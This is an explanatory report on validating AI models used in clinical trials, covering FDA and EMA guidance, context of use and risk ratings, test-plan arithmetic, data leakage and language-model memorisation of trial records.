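# Validating AI models used in clinical trials, from context of use to model revision

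## Where AI models enter clinical trials and what validation must show

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. Before it begins, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) writes a protocol that specifies who may take part, what each participant receives, what staff measure and when, and how statisticians will analyse the results. In a randomised trial, participants are assigned by chance to two or more groups, called arms. One arm receives the new drug, and the control arm receives a placebo or the standard treatment. Because assignment is random, the arms should be similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a difference in outcome too large to attribute to chance is evidence that the drug caused it.

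A trial's endpoint is the outcome used to judge the treatment, such as survival after two years or tumour shrinkage on a scan. Sponsors name it in the protocol in advance, because a sponsor who could choose among twenty outcomes afterwards would probably find one that made the drug look good. Sponsors also try to "blind" a trial, so that neither participants nor staff know who is in which arm and their hopes don't bias the measurements. Drugs usually go through small early trials to find safe doses before the large Phase III trials that supply most of the evidence for approval.

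According to *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues, 2025), Phase III trials often cost more than $500 million and last several years, and trials typically exclude more than 75% of patients. Sponsors hope that AI models can lower the cost and let more patients take part. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

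Models can enter a trial at several points. Before anyone enrols, a model can search health records for patients who meet the entry criteria. If it misses some kinds of eligible patient, the trial will study a narrower population than its sponsor believes. After enrolment, a model can predict which participants face a particular risk. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. The sponsor wants a model to identify participants who can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation in hospital, but a participant wrongly sent home could die from the reaction.

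A model can also score the endpoint, for instance by reading scans or biopsy slides in place of a specialist. Its errors may not harm the patient but can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the drug. Errors that affect both arms equally usually make the difference between them harder to detect and can hide a real benefit, while errors that affect one arm more can make a drug appear beneficial when it isn't.

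Other models are used to help compare the trial's arms. A prognostic score uses data collected at the start to predict how a patient would fare under the control treatment. Statisticians can use it to reduce the noise in the result. A digital twin is a computational model that predicts an individual patient's course under a stated treatment. Van der Schaar and colleagues want to use twins to supplement control arms, so that fewer real patients need to take the placebo, and to stand in for participants who drop out.

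Finally, AI models are used in operations, such as allocating staff, managing workflows and drafting documents for the regulator. The FDA's draft guidance excludes these uses, along with drug discovery, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The guidance would therefore cover a scheduling tool that delayed safety visits, even if the tool were labelled operational.

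### Three meanings of "validation"

People in different fields use "validation" to mean different kinds of work, so a sponsor may do one kind thoroughly while a reader assumes it did another.

Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning. They usually fit several versions of a model, with different structures or settings, to training data, which set each version's internal parameters, such as the weights in a neural network. They then compare the versions on a further set of patients, which many engineers call the "validation set", and keep the best. The best version's score on that set overstates its performance, because its lead over the others is partly luck with those particular patients. The FDA calls these patients' records tuning data, groups them with the training data as development data, and notes in a footnote that it does not use the word "validation" in this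 context. A sponsor who tells the agency that a model "passed validation" on tuning data is therefore reporting a development result.

Statisticians and clinical researchers more often use "validation" to mean testing a finished model on test data, which the developers have kept apart and use only to measure performance. The FDA suggests taking the test data from a different clinical trial or health care system as one way to keep them independent of the development data. The model's score on the test data estimates how well it will perform on new patients like those in the test.

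Regulators need to know whether a model is fit for a particular purpose, and a good test score alone doesn't show that. The Drug A model might rank patients by risk very well and still send home one in ten of those who go on to react, or do no better than a blood test the hospital already runs, or produce a number that the night staff ignore. The FDA uses the term "credibility", which it defines as trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a question. If the role changes, the old evidence may no longer apply, even if the code stays the same.

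### The nine components and their revision

The best-known attempt to set out everything validation should cover in clinical trials is the manifesto that van der Schaar and colleagues published in June 2025. It grew out of a summit, and eleven of its seventeen authors have company affiliations: the drug makers AstraZeneca, EMD Serono, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK and Sanofi, and the consultancies Accenture and QuantumBlack. The other six are academics. No regulator signed it. Most of the authors work for firms that would have to pass its checklist or that advise such firms, which is a reason to look closely at how demanding the checklist is.

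The manifesto promotes two technologies, digital twins and causal inference. Causal inference is a family of methods for estimating what a treatment causes, as opposed to what is merely associated with it. In particular, these methods estimate the conditional treatment effect, which is the average effect among patients with given characteristics. The validation framework applies to both technologies and has nine components.

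1. Define the context of use: specify the model's task and its place in the trial.
2. Establish data integrity and relevance: check that the data are complete and represent the patients whom the model will meet.
3. Conduct a multifaceted assessment: measure predictive accuracy, calibration (whether predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies) and robustness (whether performance holds when, for example, data are missing).
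4. Validate clinical interpretability: make sure clinicians can understand the outputs and act on them.
5. Benchmark against traditional methods: compare, for instance, a control arm extended with digital twins against an ordinary placebo arm.
6. Integrate validation in real-world settings: run the model alongside a live trial, or test it on past ones.
7. Address ethical and regulatory considerations, among them privacy and bias.
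8. Establish a feedback loop: use the results to improve the model.
9. Report the validation results, including how the team dealt with each of the other components.

The framework's list of topics is hard to fault, but it sets no pass mark for accuracy or calibration, no sample size for the test, and no rule for when to stop using a model that is going wrong. Suppose two sponsors each test a Drug A model and report that it caught every reaction, but one had 5 reactions in its test data and the other had 200. Both tests would count as a multifaceted assessment under the framework, though the first is much weaker evidence. With 5 reactions in the test data, a model that misses 45% of reactions would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. With 200, a model would need a miss rate of about 1.5% to have the same chance of a perfect score.

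The sixth component, "real-world validation", is also less strict than its name suggests. Van der Schaar and colleagues allow retrospective tests on historical trial data to count as real-world validation of causal models, so a team could satisfy this component with a model that had never run during a trial.

The manifesto's framework can reasonably leave out numerical thresholds, because any single threshold would be wrong for most uses. A miss rate that would be intolerable when detecting life-threatening reactions might be acceptable in a tool that suggests which hospitals to recruit from. Sponsors therefore need to choose and justify their own threshold before they see the results, which the framework doesn't require.

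A revised version, *Causal inference and digital twins* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 23 June 2026 with a new title and a new lead author. All seventeen original authors remained and two joined. A few paragraphs of prose replace the nine-row table and still cover all nine components, some in only half a sentence. The more interesting changes are in how much the authors now claim.

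In 2025, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggested that digital twins could make it unnecessary to repeat a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends, and devoted an appendix to the idea. Their journal article drops the suggestion and describes fully synthetic control arms as something regulators are still evaluating. It also distinguishes between exploring and designing trials, monitoring them while they run, and confirming a drug's effect for a regulator. In the confirmatory setting, they write, both technologies must keep to "narrow, pre-specified, rigorously validated roles". Their example of a workable route is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, which adds a prognostic score to an otherwise conventional analysis. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's counterpart to the FDA, has issued a qualification opinion on PROCOVA.

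Two changes directly affect testing. First, for causal models, the revision requires examining the assumptions behind the estimate, including exchangeability (patients who got different treatments were otherwise comparable), positivity (every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment) and consistency (the treatment in the data is the one the prediction refers to). Accuracy on observed outcomes can't test these assumptions, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. Second, the comparator, the existing method against which the model is measured, is now standard statistical or pharmacological modelling. In 2025 the examples were placebo arms and clinicians' own knowledge. The new comparator is often harder to beat, and it is the right one if the question is whether AI adds anything. The revision still sets no thresholds.

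### What the regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 divides the work into seven steps. In step 1 the sponsor states the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision the model helps to address. In step 2 the sponsor defines the context of use. In step 3 the sponsor rates the model risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. This rating determines how much evidence the agency expects. In step 4 the sponsor writes a plan for gathering that evidence, covering the model, its development data, its training and its evaluation on test data. The sponsor then carries out the plan (step 5), reports the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and determines whether the model is adequate for the context of use (step 7). If the sponsor or the FDA finds it inadequate, the options range from adding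 other evidence to no longer using the model for that purpose.

The FDA took the main ideas of the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Its Drug A example covers only those steps because, the FDA explains, the right activities afterwards depend on the details of each programme. Sponsors therefore have a worked example of how to rate the risk, but not of how to show that it is under control.

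Still, the FDA's steps, unlike the nine components, put the plan before the results. The FDA urges sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency early, and the report must disclose any deviations from it. The draft is also more specific about measurement. It lists sensitivity, specificity, the area under the ROC curve (a summary of how well a model ranks patients) and several other measures, and asks for a confidence interval on every performance estimate. It sets no required values, beyond the principle that high-risk models should face stricter criteria than low-risk ones. The FDA uses "calibration" only to mean adjusting a trained model's output. None of the measures it names would reveal that patients given a 5% risk actually have a 15% risk, though its general request to describe the agreement between predictions and observed data leaves room for a measure that would.

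A year later the two agencies issued a much shorter text. FDA (2026) announced it on 14 January, and EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten principles, each with a sentence or a few of explanation:

1. human-centric by design
2. risk-based approach
3. adherence to standards
4. clear context of use
5. multidisciplinary expertise
6. data governance and documentation
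7. model design and development practices
8. risk-based performance assessment
9. life cycle management
10. clear, essential information

Most of them restate what careful developers would accept anyway. The eighth is somewhat more demanding because it extends the assessment to the complete system, including how people interact with the AI.

The table shows where each text deals with each stage of validation. The numbers refer to the components, steps and principles above.

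| Stage | Nine components (2025) | FDA draft, seven steps (2025) | Joint principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and context of use | 1 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| Rating the model's risk | – | 3 | 2 |
| Fitness of the data | 2 | 4 | 6, 7 |
| Accuracy, calibration, robustness | 3 | 4, 5 (calibration only by implication) | 7, 8 (calibration not named) |
| Interpretability | 4 | 4 (description of the model) | 7, 10 |
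| Comparison with existing methods | 5 | – | – |
| Trying the model in a running trial | 6 | – | 8 (in part) |
| Ethics and legal compliance | 7 | – (existing law applies) | 1, 3 |
| Reporting | 9 | 6 | 6, 10 |
| Decision on adequacy | – | 7 | – |
| Revision and monitoring | 8 | 7, and a separate section on maintenance | 9 |

The academics and companies want a model compared with existing methods and tested in realistic conditions, but they do not say who decides whether it has passed. The FDA's seven steps include one for that decision, but a sponsor could complete them all without learning whether a simple regression would have done as well.

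### Legal standing in December 2026

None of these texts is legally binding. The manifesto and its revision are publications by private authors. The FDA's document is marked "Draft — Not for Implementation", and even a final version would consist of recommendations, so sponsors could use another approach that satisfies the law. The ten principles are not formal guidance either, as the lawyer Craig Bleifer (2026) points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*. EMA expects them to underpin later guidance, and an EU guideline that builds on the agency's 2024 reflection paper is already in preparation. Sponsors must still follow the ordinary law on trials, including the American rules on informed consent, ethics boards and investigational drugs, and the FDA notes that this law applies to AI too.

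The FDA had not finalized the draft by early December 2026. In June Anindita Saha, an FDA official, told an industry meeting that the agency was working to finalize it and going through more than 1,400 comments, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *DIA*. AI is also among the 14 topics on the drug centre's agenda of 85 planned guidance documents, many carried over from the previous agenda, according to Regulatory Focus' *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Turnover in the agency's leadership makes the timetable hard to predict. The commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide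 effort.

The final version may have a different title, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". FDA has done so in new public documents since 16 November (FDA, 2026). The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies. Existing guidance documents keep their wording until their next substantive revision, and sponsors face no new requirement.

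## Defining the context of use and the model's risk

Saying that a model "predicts reactions to Drug A" is too vague to test. The same model could be used to decide who enters the trial, who goes home after a dose, or whose records a safety committee reads first, and its mistakes would cause different harm in each case. The FDA's draft therefore starts with the question of interest. In the Drug A example, the sponsor wants to know which participants are at low enough risk to not need inpatient monitoring after dosing. "Can AI make monitoring safer?" would not work as a question of interest, because no single test result could answer it.

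### Writing the context of use

The context of use describes the model's role in answering that question. The FDA wants sponsors to describe in detail what they will model, how they will use the outputs, and whether they will also use other information, such as animal or clinical studies, to answer the question. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), which covers models that predict how cancer patients respond to treatment, is more specific. It requires developers to define the model's inputs and outputs, and to define the target population much as a trial defines its entry criteria.

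One example is a model that predicts, at the time of diagnosis, whether a woman with triple-negative breast cancer (an aggressive form of the disease) will respond to standard treatment. Doctors could then offer a different treatment to women who probably won't respond. The phrase "at the time of diagnosis" rules out any input that arrives later. A model that also used a scan taken after the first round of chemotherapy might score much better, but it couldn't be used to choose the first treatment.

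In the FDA's example, the sponsor got the idea for the Drug A model from earlier trials, in which all participants stayed in hospital but some turned out to be at low risk. The table expands the example into a full statement. The entries in italics are hypothetical because the FDA's example does not cover them.

| Element | Drug A, model decides alone |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low enough risk to go home after dosing? |
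| Inputs | Baseline characteristics and laboratory values |
| Output | Low risk or high risk |
| Population | *Adults who meet the new trial's entry criteria* |
| Time of use | *Once, on the day of the first dose, before dosing* |
| Who acts on the output | Staff follow it without review: low-risk participants go home, high-risk participants stay 24 hours |
| Other evidence | None |
| Exclusions | *Later doses, and anyone with a missing laboratory value or severe kidney disease; all of these participants stay in hospital* |

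The last row is easy to forget. If a participant's blood sample is lost, many programs fill the gap with an average value, so without a stated exclusion the participant might be sent home based on a result that was never measured. An exclusion also needs a default action, or the night staff will have to decide for themselves what to do.

A sponsor can't treat this statement as an internal document. The Drug A model's output changes how intensively staff monitor a patient, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that acting on a model's output in this way may need explicit pre-specification and regulatory approval.

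### Rating the risk

Model risk combines model influence (how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision would do). For Drug A, the FDA expects influence to be high because only the model determines where a participant spends the night. Consequence is also high because a reaction at home could be fatal. The model risk is therefore high.

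The agency contrasts this with Drug B, an injectable medicine sold in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to inspect images of every vial and flag those with the wrong fill volume. Consequence is again high because, if a vial is underfilled, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount or may pool several vials to make one dose. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch, so the FDA rates influence as low and model risk as medium.

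The FDA presents the scheme as a matrix in which risk rises with either rating, and it wants the two ratings made independently. For Drug B, the risk is not low despite the low rating for influence, because the consequence is high.

The example slightly understates the AI system's influence. Measuring a sample from each batch will reveal a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a badly set filling machine, but will rarely reveal isolated bad vials. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance that the sample includes any of the 10 is about 2%. The AI system is therefore almost the only safeguard against isolated faults, and its influence on them is close to high. A sponsor who claims that other evidence lowers a model's influence should say which of the model's errors that evidence would reveal.

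This scheme draws on ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The ideas that the FDA took from it apply well to AI because they concern the decision, not the mathematics inside the model. The engineers' reasons for trusting a model apply less well. Known mechanical laws give some reason to believe a calculation of the stress in a hip implant slightly larger than any that engineers have tested. A model that learned its patterns from patient records isn't based on such laws, so more of the evidence has to come from test data.

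### Why consequence ignores the model

In a footnote, the FDA tells sponsors to judge decision consequence from the question of interest alone, regardless of how they use the model. Otherwise a sponsor could argue in a circle that because the model is very accurate, wrong decisions will be rare and the consequence is therefore low, so the agency needs little evidence of its accuracy. Safeguards would also count twice, first by lowering the model's influence and then by lowering the consequence.

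The same footnote recommends considering the harm's probability as well as its severity. This need not make the reasoning circular. For Drug A, the relevant probability is the chance that a participant reacts at all, which the sponsor can take from earlier trials without assuming anything about the model. If 5% of participants react, about 20 people in a new 400-person trial would have the reaction, and a high rating would be hard to dispute. If only one person in 100,000 reacted, a sponsor could fairly argue for a lower rating.

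A sponsor can change the model's influence, but not the consequence. One way would be to require a blood test six hours after dosing and send participants home only if both the model and the test indicate low risk. Suppose the model misses 5% of the people who go on to react and the blood test misses 20%. If the errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of reactors. But both might fail on the same unusual patients. In the worst case, every reactor the model misses would also pass the blood test, which would then add no protection. The sponsor needs data on how the model and test perform together before claiming the lower rating.

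### Turning the statement into a test plan

The sponsor next writes what the FDA calls a credibility assessment plan. It can bring an outline to an early meeting, if the outline covers the question of interest, the context of use, the risk rating and the proposed tests, and add detail after hearing the agency's views. The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, its data and its training, but for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on its list and more. The draft sets no acceptance criteria, meaning the results that the model must achieve to pass, so the sponsor has to work them out from the harm a wrong output could cause.

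For Drug A the reasoning could go as follows. About 20 of the 400 participants will react. Suppose the sponsor's physicians and the trial's ethics board agree that, on average, no more than one of these reactions should happen at home. The model may then miss at most 5% of reactors. A measured miss rate just under 5% wouldn't be enough, because a worse model could achieve it by luck. So the sponsor adds a condition: if the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing so few misses must be below 5%. For a test with *n* reactors, of whom the model misses *m*, the condition is

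P(X ≤ *m*) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability 0.05.

If the model misses nobody, the left side is 0.95 to the power *n*. With 50 reactors this is 0.077, so even a perfect score would fail. The test needs at least 59 reactors, which at a 5% reaction rate means records from about 1,180 participants. With 200 reactors, from about 4,000 participants, the model passes if it misses four or fewer. It fails with five misses, even though that is only 2.5% of reactors, because a model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss five or fewer about 6% of the time, which is slightly too often.

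A sponsor can do this arithmetic before opening the test data to learn whether the test is worth running. Tsopra and colleagues argue more generally that the size of the test sample should follow from the hypothesis and the difference that matters, as in a randomised trial, and that evaluation doesn't necessarily require "big data". They also want developers to include patients consecutively or at random, from several sites, so that the test patients resemble those the model will be used on. A sponsor who reached 200 reactors by picking the most obvious cases would have enough reactors, but the result would be misleading.

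The plan needs a threshold for usefulness as well as a limit on misses, because a model that keeps everyone in hospital never misses a reaction. For instance, the plan could require the model to send home at least half of all participants. It also needs a comparator, such as current practice, in which everyone stays. Current practice allows no reactions at home, so the model can't be safer. It can only come acceptably close on safety, which statisticians call non-inferiority, in return for fewer nights in hospital. A cut-off on a single blood value is a more demanding comparator, because if it sends home as many participants with as few misses, the sponsor doesn't need the model.

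The plan should also say what happens if the model fails. The FDA lists five possibilities:

- add other types of evidence, which lowers the model's influence
- test more rigorously or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

All five are reasonable, but a sponsor who chooses after seeing the results will be tempted by the quickest. Adding a physician's signature and declaring the model's influence lower takes much less time than building a better model. For Drug A, the plan could state that if the model fails, everyone stays for 24 hours until a revised model passes on new test data. The data must be new because once developers have studied the patients the model missed, they will adjust it to catch them, which makes those patients' records development data.

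### Drug A as advice to a physician

Now suppose that the sponsor changes one row of the context of use. A physician sees the model's risk estimate along with the laboratory values and decides whether the participant may go home. The question of interest is the same, so the consequence is still high. The model's influence may fall, but the sponsor can't assume so. Sampling Drug B's vials measures volume directly and independently of the AI system. But a physician who looks at the same baseline data the model uses and nearly always agrees with its estimate adds very little, and the model's estimate still determines the decision in practice.

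The tests change more than the risk rating does. When a person is involved in the decision, the FDA wants the evaluation to cover the performance of the "human-AI team", not only the model. The sponsor could have physicians read past participants' records, some with the model's estimate and some without, and count how many participants who had reactions the physicians would have sent home.

| Part of the plan | Model decides alone | Model advises a physician |
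|---|---|---|
| Population | 4,000 participants in an earlier trial, of whom 200 reacted | The same records, read by physicians like those in the new trial |
| Measure | Reactors whom the model rates low risk | Reactors whom the physician sends home |
| Comparator | 24-hour stay for everyone; cut-off on one blood value | The same two, and physicians without the model |
| Acceptance threshold | At most 4 of 200 reactors missed; at least half of participants sent home | The same limits for the physicians' decisions, with an allowance for differences between physicians |
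| After a failure | Everyone stays 24 hours; a revised model needs new test data | The same, and the sponsor also reviews how the estimate is displayed and explained |

The team can fail where the model alone would pass. Suppose the model rates 4 of the 200 reactors as low risk, which is just within the limit. The physicians catch 2 of these 4, but they also overrule the model on 5 of the 196 reactors it correctly rated high risk, and send them home. The team has now missed 7 reactors and fails. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, and neither would a general assurance that "a physician makes the final decision".

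Under the FDA's draft on drugs, giving the decision to a physician may lower the model's risk rating, but it also adds the readers' study to the plan. Sponsors may expect a physician's involvement to bring lighter treatment because, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has relaxed its device oversight of certain decision-support tools whose analysis clinicians can review independently. Whether a particular model legally counts as a device is a separate question, which the draft doesn't address.

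### Weak points of the approach

The FDA acknowledges that the ratings depend on judgement. It offers no scale for influence, so one expert could call the physician's version of Drug A medium risk and another could call it high. The sponsor also has an incentive to choose a lower rating, because it means less work. The main safeguard is early discussion with the agency, which is voluntary.

The readers' study removes some of the guesswork by showing how often physicians depart from what the model alone would have decided. In the example above, they did so for 7 of the 200 reactors, or 3.5%. If the figure is similar among the other participants, the model's output determines nearly every decision, and a sponsor would struggle to defend a rating below high. However, physicians who agree with the model may have reached the same view on their own. Their decisions without the model's estimate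 help to show whether they followed the model or agreed with it independently.

The lack of numerical thresholds is harder to fix from outside the agency. The 5% limit for Drug A came from a judgement that one reaction at home per 400 participants was tolerable. Another sponsor with a similar drug might accept three, and the draft doesn't specify which is right. Sponsors that write the number down in advance can't change it to suit the results, but they could still choose a lax one. The FDA and the ethics board have to prevent that, and they can do so only if the sponsor shows them its reasoning as well as the number.

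The draft's scope also has a gap, because the sponsor makes the first judgement about whether an operational use is harmless enough to be exempt. For example, a model that decides which hospitals the sponsor's staff should visit to check trial records could make the trial's result wrong, even though it looks like a tool for allocating travel budgets. If it schedules few visits to hospitals with a good history, mistakes in their endpoint data may go uncorrected. The sponsor should ask what would change in the trial if the model's output were wrong, whatever department runs the software. The FDA invites sponsors who are unsure to contact it early.

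### What commenters asked for and how the FDA has responded

The risk framework drew more comments than any other specific part of the draft. Of the 98 commenters, 54 came from regulated industry, including its trade associations, 11 were technology companies and 8 were scientific or academic experts. About half of their 1,455 comments were general, and 472 of the remaining 749 concerned the risk framework. Gabriel Innes, an FDA official, gave these figures at a public workshop on 7 October 2025. They appear in the slides, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that the FDA founded with Duke University.

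Innes lists clearer scope, clearer terminology and examples of use among the large themes. Medtech Insight's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development* likewise reports that commenters wanted more guidance from the agency. In *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Eglovitch (2025) reports that speakers at a legal conference in December 2025, after the workshop, were still calling for more clarity about AI that companies use to develop or make a product but that is not part of it.

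So far the FDA has mostly responded by restating its approach. Innes's slides, published by CTTI, give Drug A and Drug B the ratings they have in the draft and repeat, for several of the seven steps, that the agency's requests will be proportionate to model risk. Clinical Trial Vanguard's *AI at the Crossroads* reports from his talk that the agency expects comprehensive validation, transparency about data sources, and extensive documentation of performance for high-risk models, such as one that decides who needs inpatient monitoring. Neither the slides nor the reported talk specifies how many missed reactions are too many.

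The scope changed slightly. The draft excludes drug discovery outright, while the CTTI slides exclude it "except in very specific situations", without naming any. Regulatory Focus reported in July 2026 that the drug centre had since added to its plans a supplemental guideline on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

The workshop's official summary, CTTI's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Development* (2026), calls for clear, harmonised rules and early contact with regulators. Until the rules are clearer, sponsors rely on that contact. The FDA offers several routes, including a formal meeting before the sponsor applies to test the drug in people and a drug centre programme for discussing AI in trial designs. A sponsor who brings the Drug A plan to such a meeting can ask whether four misses in 200 would be acceptable.

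## Test data and measures of accuracy

The Drug A plan limits how many reactors the model may miss in the test data. That limit protects participants in the new trial only if the people in the test data resemble them and the model was developed without access to the outcomes in the test data.

### Choosing the test data

Under the FDA's draft, test data should be "fit for use", which means relevant and reliable. Relevant data contain the key variables and enough representative participants. Reliable data are accurate, complete and traceable, so an inspector could follow a potassium value in the test file back to the laboratory's report. The agency also wants sponsors to justify any overlap between the test and development data, and to explain why the test data apply to the context of use.

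Drug A's earlier trials suit the purpose in one important respect: every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours, so staff had a good chance of seeing every reaction. If the sponsor instead reused data from a trial in which staff had sent participants home because the model rated them low-risk, some of those participants might have had a mild reaction and not reported it. The data would list them as non-reactors whom the model rated correctly, so the model would look more accurate than it is because its own ratings had led staff to miss reactions. Other mismatches are easier to spot. An earlier trial may have used a lower dose, which caused fewer reactions, or a laboratory method that gives slightly higher values.

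Whether past trials or hospital records are the better source of test data depends on the model's context of use. Tsopra and colleagues point out that trial data are homogeneous and highly reliable but come from a selected population, while hospital records cover more varied patients but need far more cleaning because clinicians collected them for care, not research. For a model that will run inside a trial, data from a similar trial are usually closer to the context of use. A model that searches hospital records for eligible patients needs to be tested on hospital records.

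Many developers set aside about a fifth of their own data, chosen at random, for testing. Tsopra and colleagues accept this during development, but not as evidence that a model will work elsewhere, because the training and test data come from the same hospitals, with the same equipment and practices.

Someone also has to keep the developers away from the test data. The EU's draft Annex 22, which covers AI in the manufacture of medicines, has unusually concrete rules for this. According to QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a company must record who opened the test data, when and how often, and the people who train the model should not have access. If they can't avoid having access, a colleague who has never seen the data must work alongside them. The annex is not final, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA planned a workshop on it for the summer of 2026. It doesn't apply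 to trials, but a trial sponsor could easily adopt the same rules.

### How answers leak into the test

Leakage means that a model gets information about the test outcomes by a route that won't exist when the model is in use. It raises the score without improving the model.

The simplest leak occurs when the same patient is in both the training and test data. If a participant received Drug A in three treatment cycles, the file has three rows for that person. A random split of the rows may put two in the training data and one in the test data, and a flexible model can then identify the person from an unusual combination of age, weight and laboratory values. Splitting by participant prevents this by keeping all of a person's rows together.

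Related records can also inflate measured accuracy. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) tried to predict which Phase III cancer trials would be completed. One simple text model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.58 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area rose to 0.67 when a random split allowed trials of the same drug to appear in both the training and test data.

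Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data. Suppose a team measures 5,000 blood markers, none of them related to the reaction. About 250 will still pass a 5% significance test by chance. If the team picks its markers using all the participants before setting some aside for testing, the chance associations will be in the test data too, and a worthless model will seem to work. Filling in missing values with an average over all participants is a milder version of the same mistake. Developers should work out every such step on the development data alone, then apply it unchanged to the test data.

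Predictors that staff record after the outcome are harder to notice, because every column in a finished file looks equally available. In a study of 422,534 hospital admissions, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone. All three reached an area under the curve of at least 0.97, but coders finalise these codes after the patient has left or died. The strongest predictors included brain death, cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care.

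The error is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on versions of the same database, favouring the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 (40%) used codes from that same stay, although the database's documentation warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only information that the record system had stored by then. For Drug A, that moment is just before the first dose. A column that counts blood tests on the first day would have to be removed, because staff order more tests when a participant looks unwell.

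Checking that inputs were available at the time of the prediction doesn't catch every problem. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) discusses a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that seems to have used orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input. Those orders exist at the time of the prediction, but a doctor who orders the drugs already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows tells the doctor little.

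### Models that remember the trial

Language models add another source of data leakage, because their training data may include information about the test cases. Fezzi's study is the best-documented example from clinical trials. It gave four language models the designs of 675 Phase III cancer trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and asked how likely each trial was to finish.

One leak came from the registry's enrolment field, which can be mistaken for part of the trial's design. For a trial that stopped early, it contains the number of patients who had joined by then. A conventional machine-learning model scored 0.716 with this field and 0.556 without it. Planned enrolment, which is known at the start, had no predictive value.

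Fezzi then tested whether the language models had memorized the trials. With the title, registry number and enrolment removed, the models still returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be deduced from a trial's design, for 43% to 69% of the trials, depending on the model. Restricting the test to trials with recently posted results didn't solve this problem, because nearly all of those trials had also ended before the models' known training cutoffs.

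The better test used 136 trials whose status became final on or after 1 December 2025, the published training cutoff of one of the models, GPT-5.5. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.72 on these trials, down from 0.90, and two of the four models were no longer clearly better than chance. The drop wasn't entirely due to models being unable to recall outcomes from training, because the later trials also differed in kind and Claude, whose own cutoff was June 2026, could have seen many of the outcomes. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was smallest on the trials that only Claude could have seen, whereas memorisation would have widened it. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain why one model beat another, but a sponsor who relied on the 0.90 would still greatly overestimate how well the model performs on new trials.

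A cleaner solution is to collect predictions before the results are public. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform that does this. Entrants predict trial results before a three-month window opens, and the platform scores only the trials whose results first become public during the window. Checking for earlier disclosure is laborious, because a result may have appeared in a press release or a financial statement. The team spent two to four hours checking each of 50 trials by hand and found an earlier disclosure for one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. In tests on two earlier sets of trials, simple statistical and neural-network models performed about as well as the language models, and sometimes better.

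Private data are another safeguard. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) rules out prior exposure in one of its case studies partly because the data had never been public. Private data would help for Drug A, but not completely. If the sponsor had published a paper reporting that most reactors had raised liver enzymes, a language model trained on that paper would have been exposed to a pattern drawn from the test participants, even though their records were never in its training data.

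### The reference standard

Accuracy is agreement with a reference standard, the measurement accepted as correct. A death certificate leaves little doubt about whether a participant died, but many endpoints involve judgement. In the Drug A trials, for example, a physician has to decide whether a rash and falling blood pressure were the drug reaction or something else, such as an infection.

When the outcome is rare, small errors in these decisions can greatly lower a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 participants truly reacted, and that the physicians recognise 95% of the true reactions but wrongly label 2% of the other participants as reactors. They would record 95 real reactions and 38 false ones, 133 in all. A perfect model would flag only the 100 true reactors, so it would match 95 of the 133 labels. Its measured sensitivity would be 71%, and it would be rejected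 under the Drug A plan.

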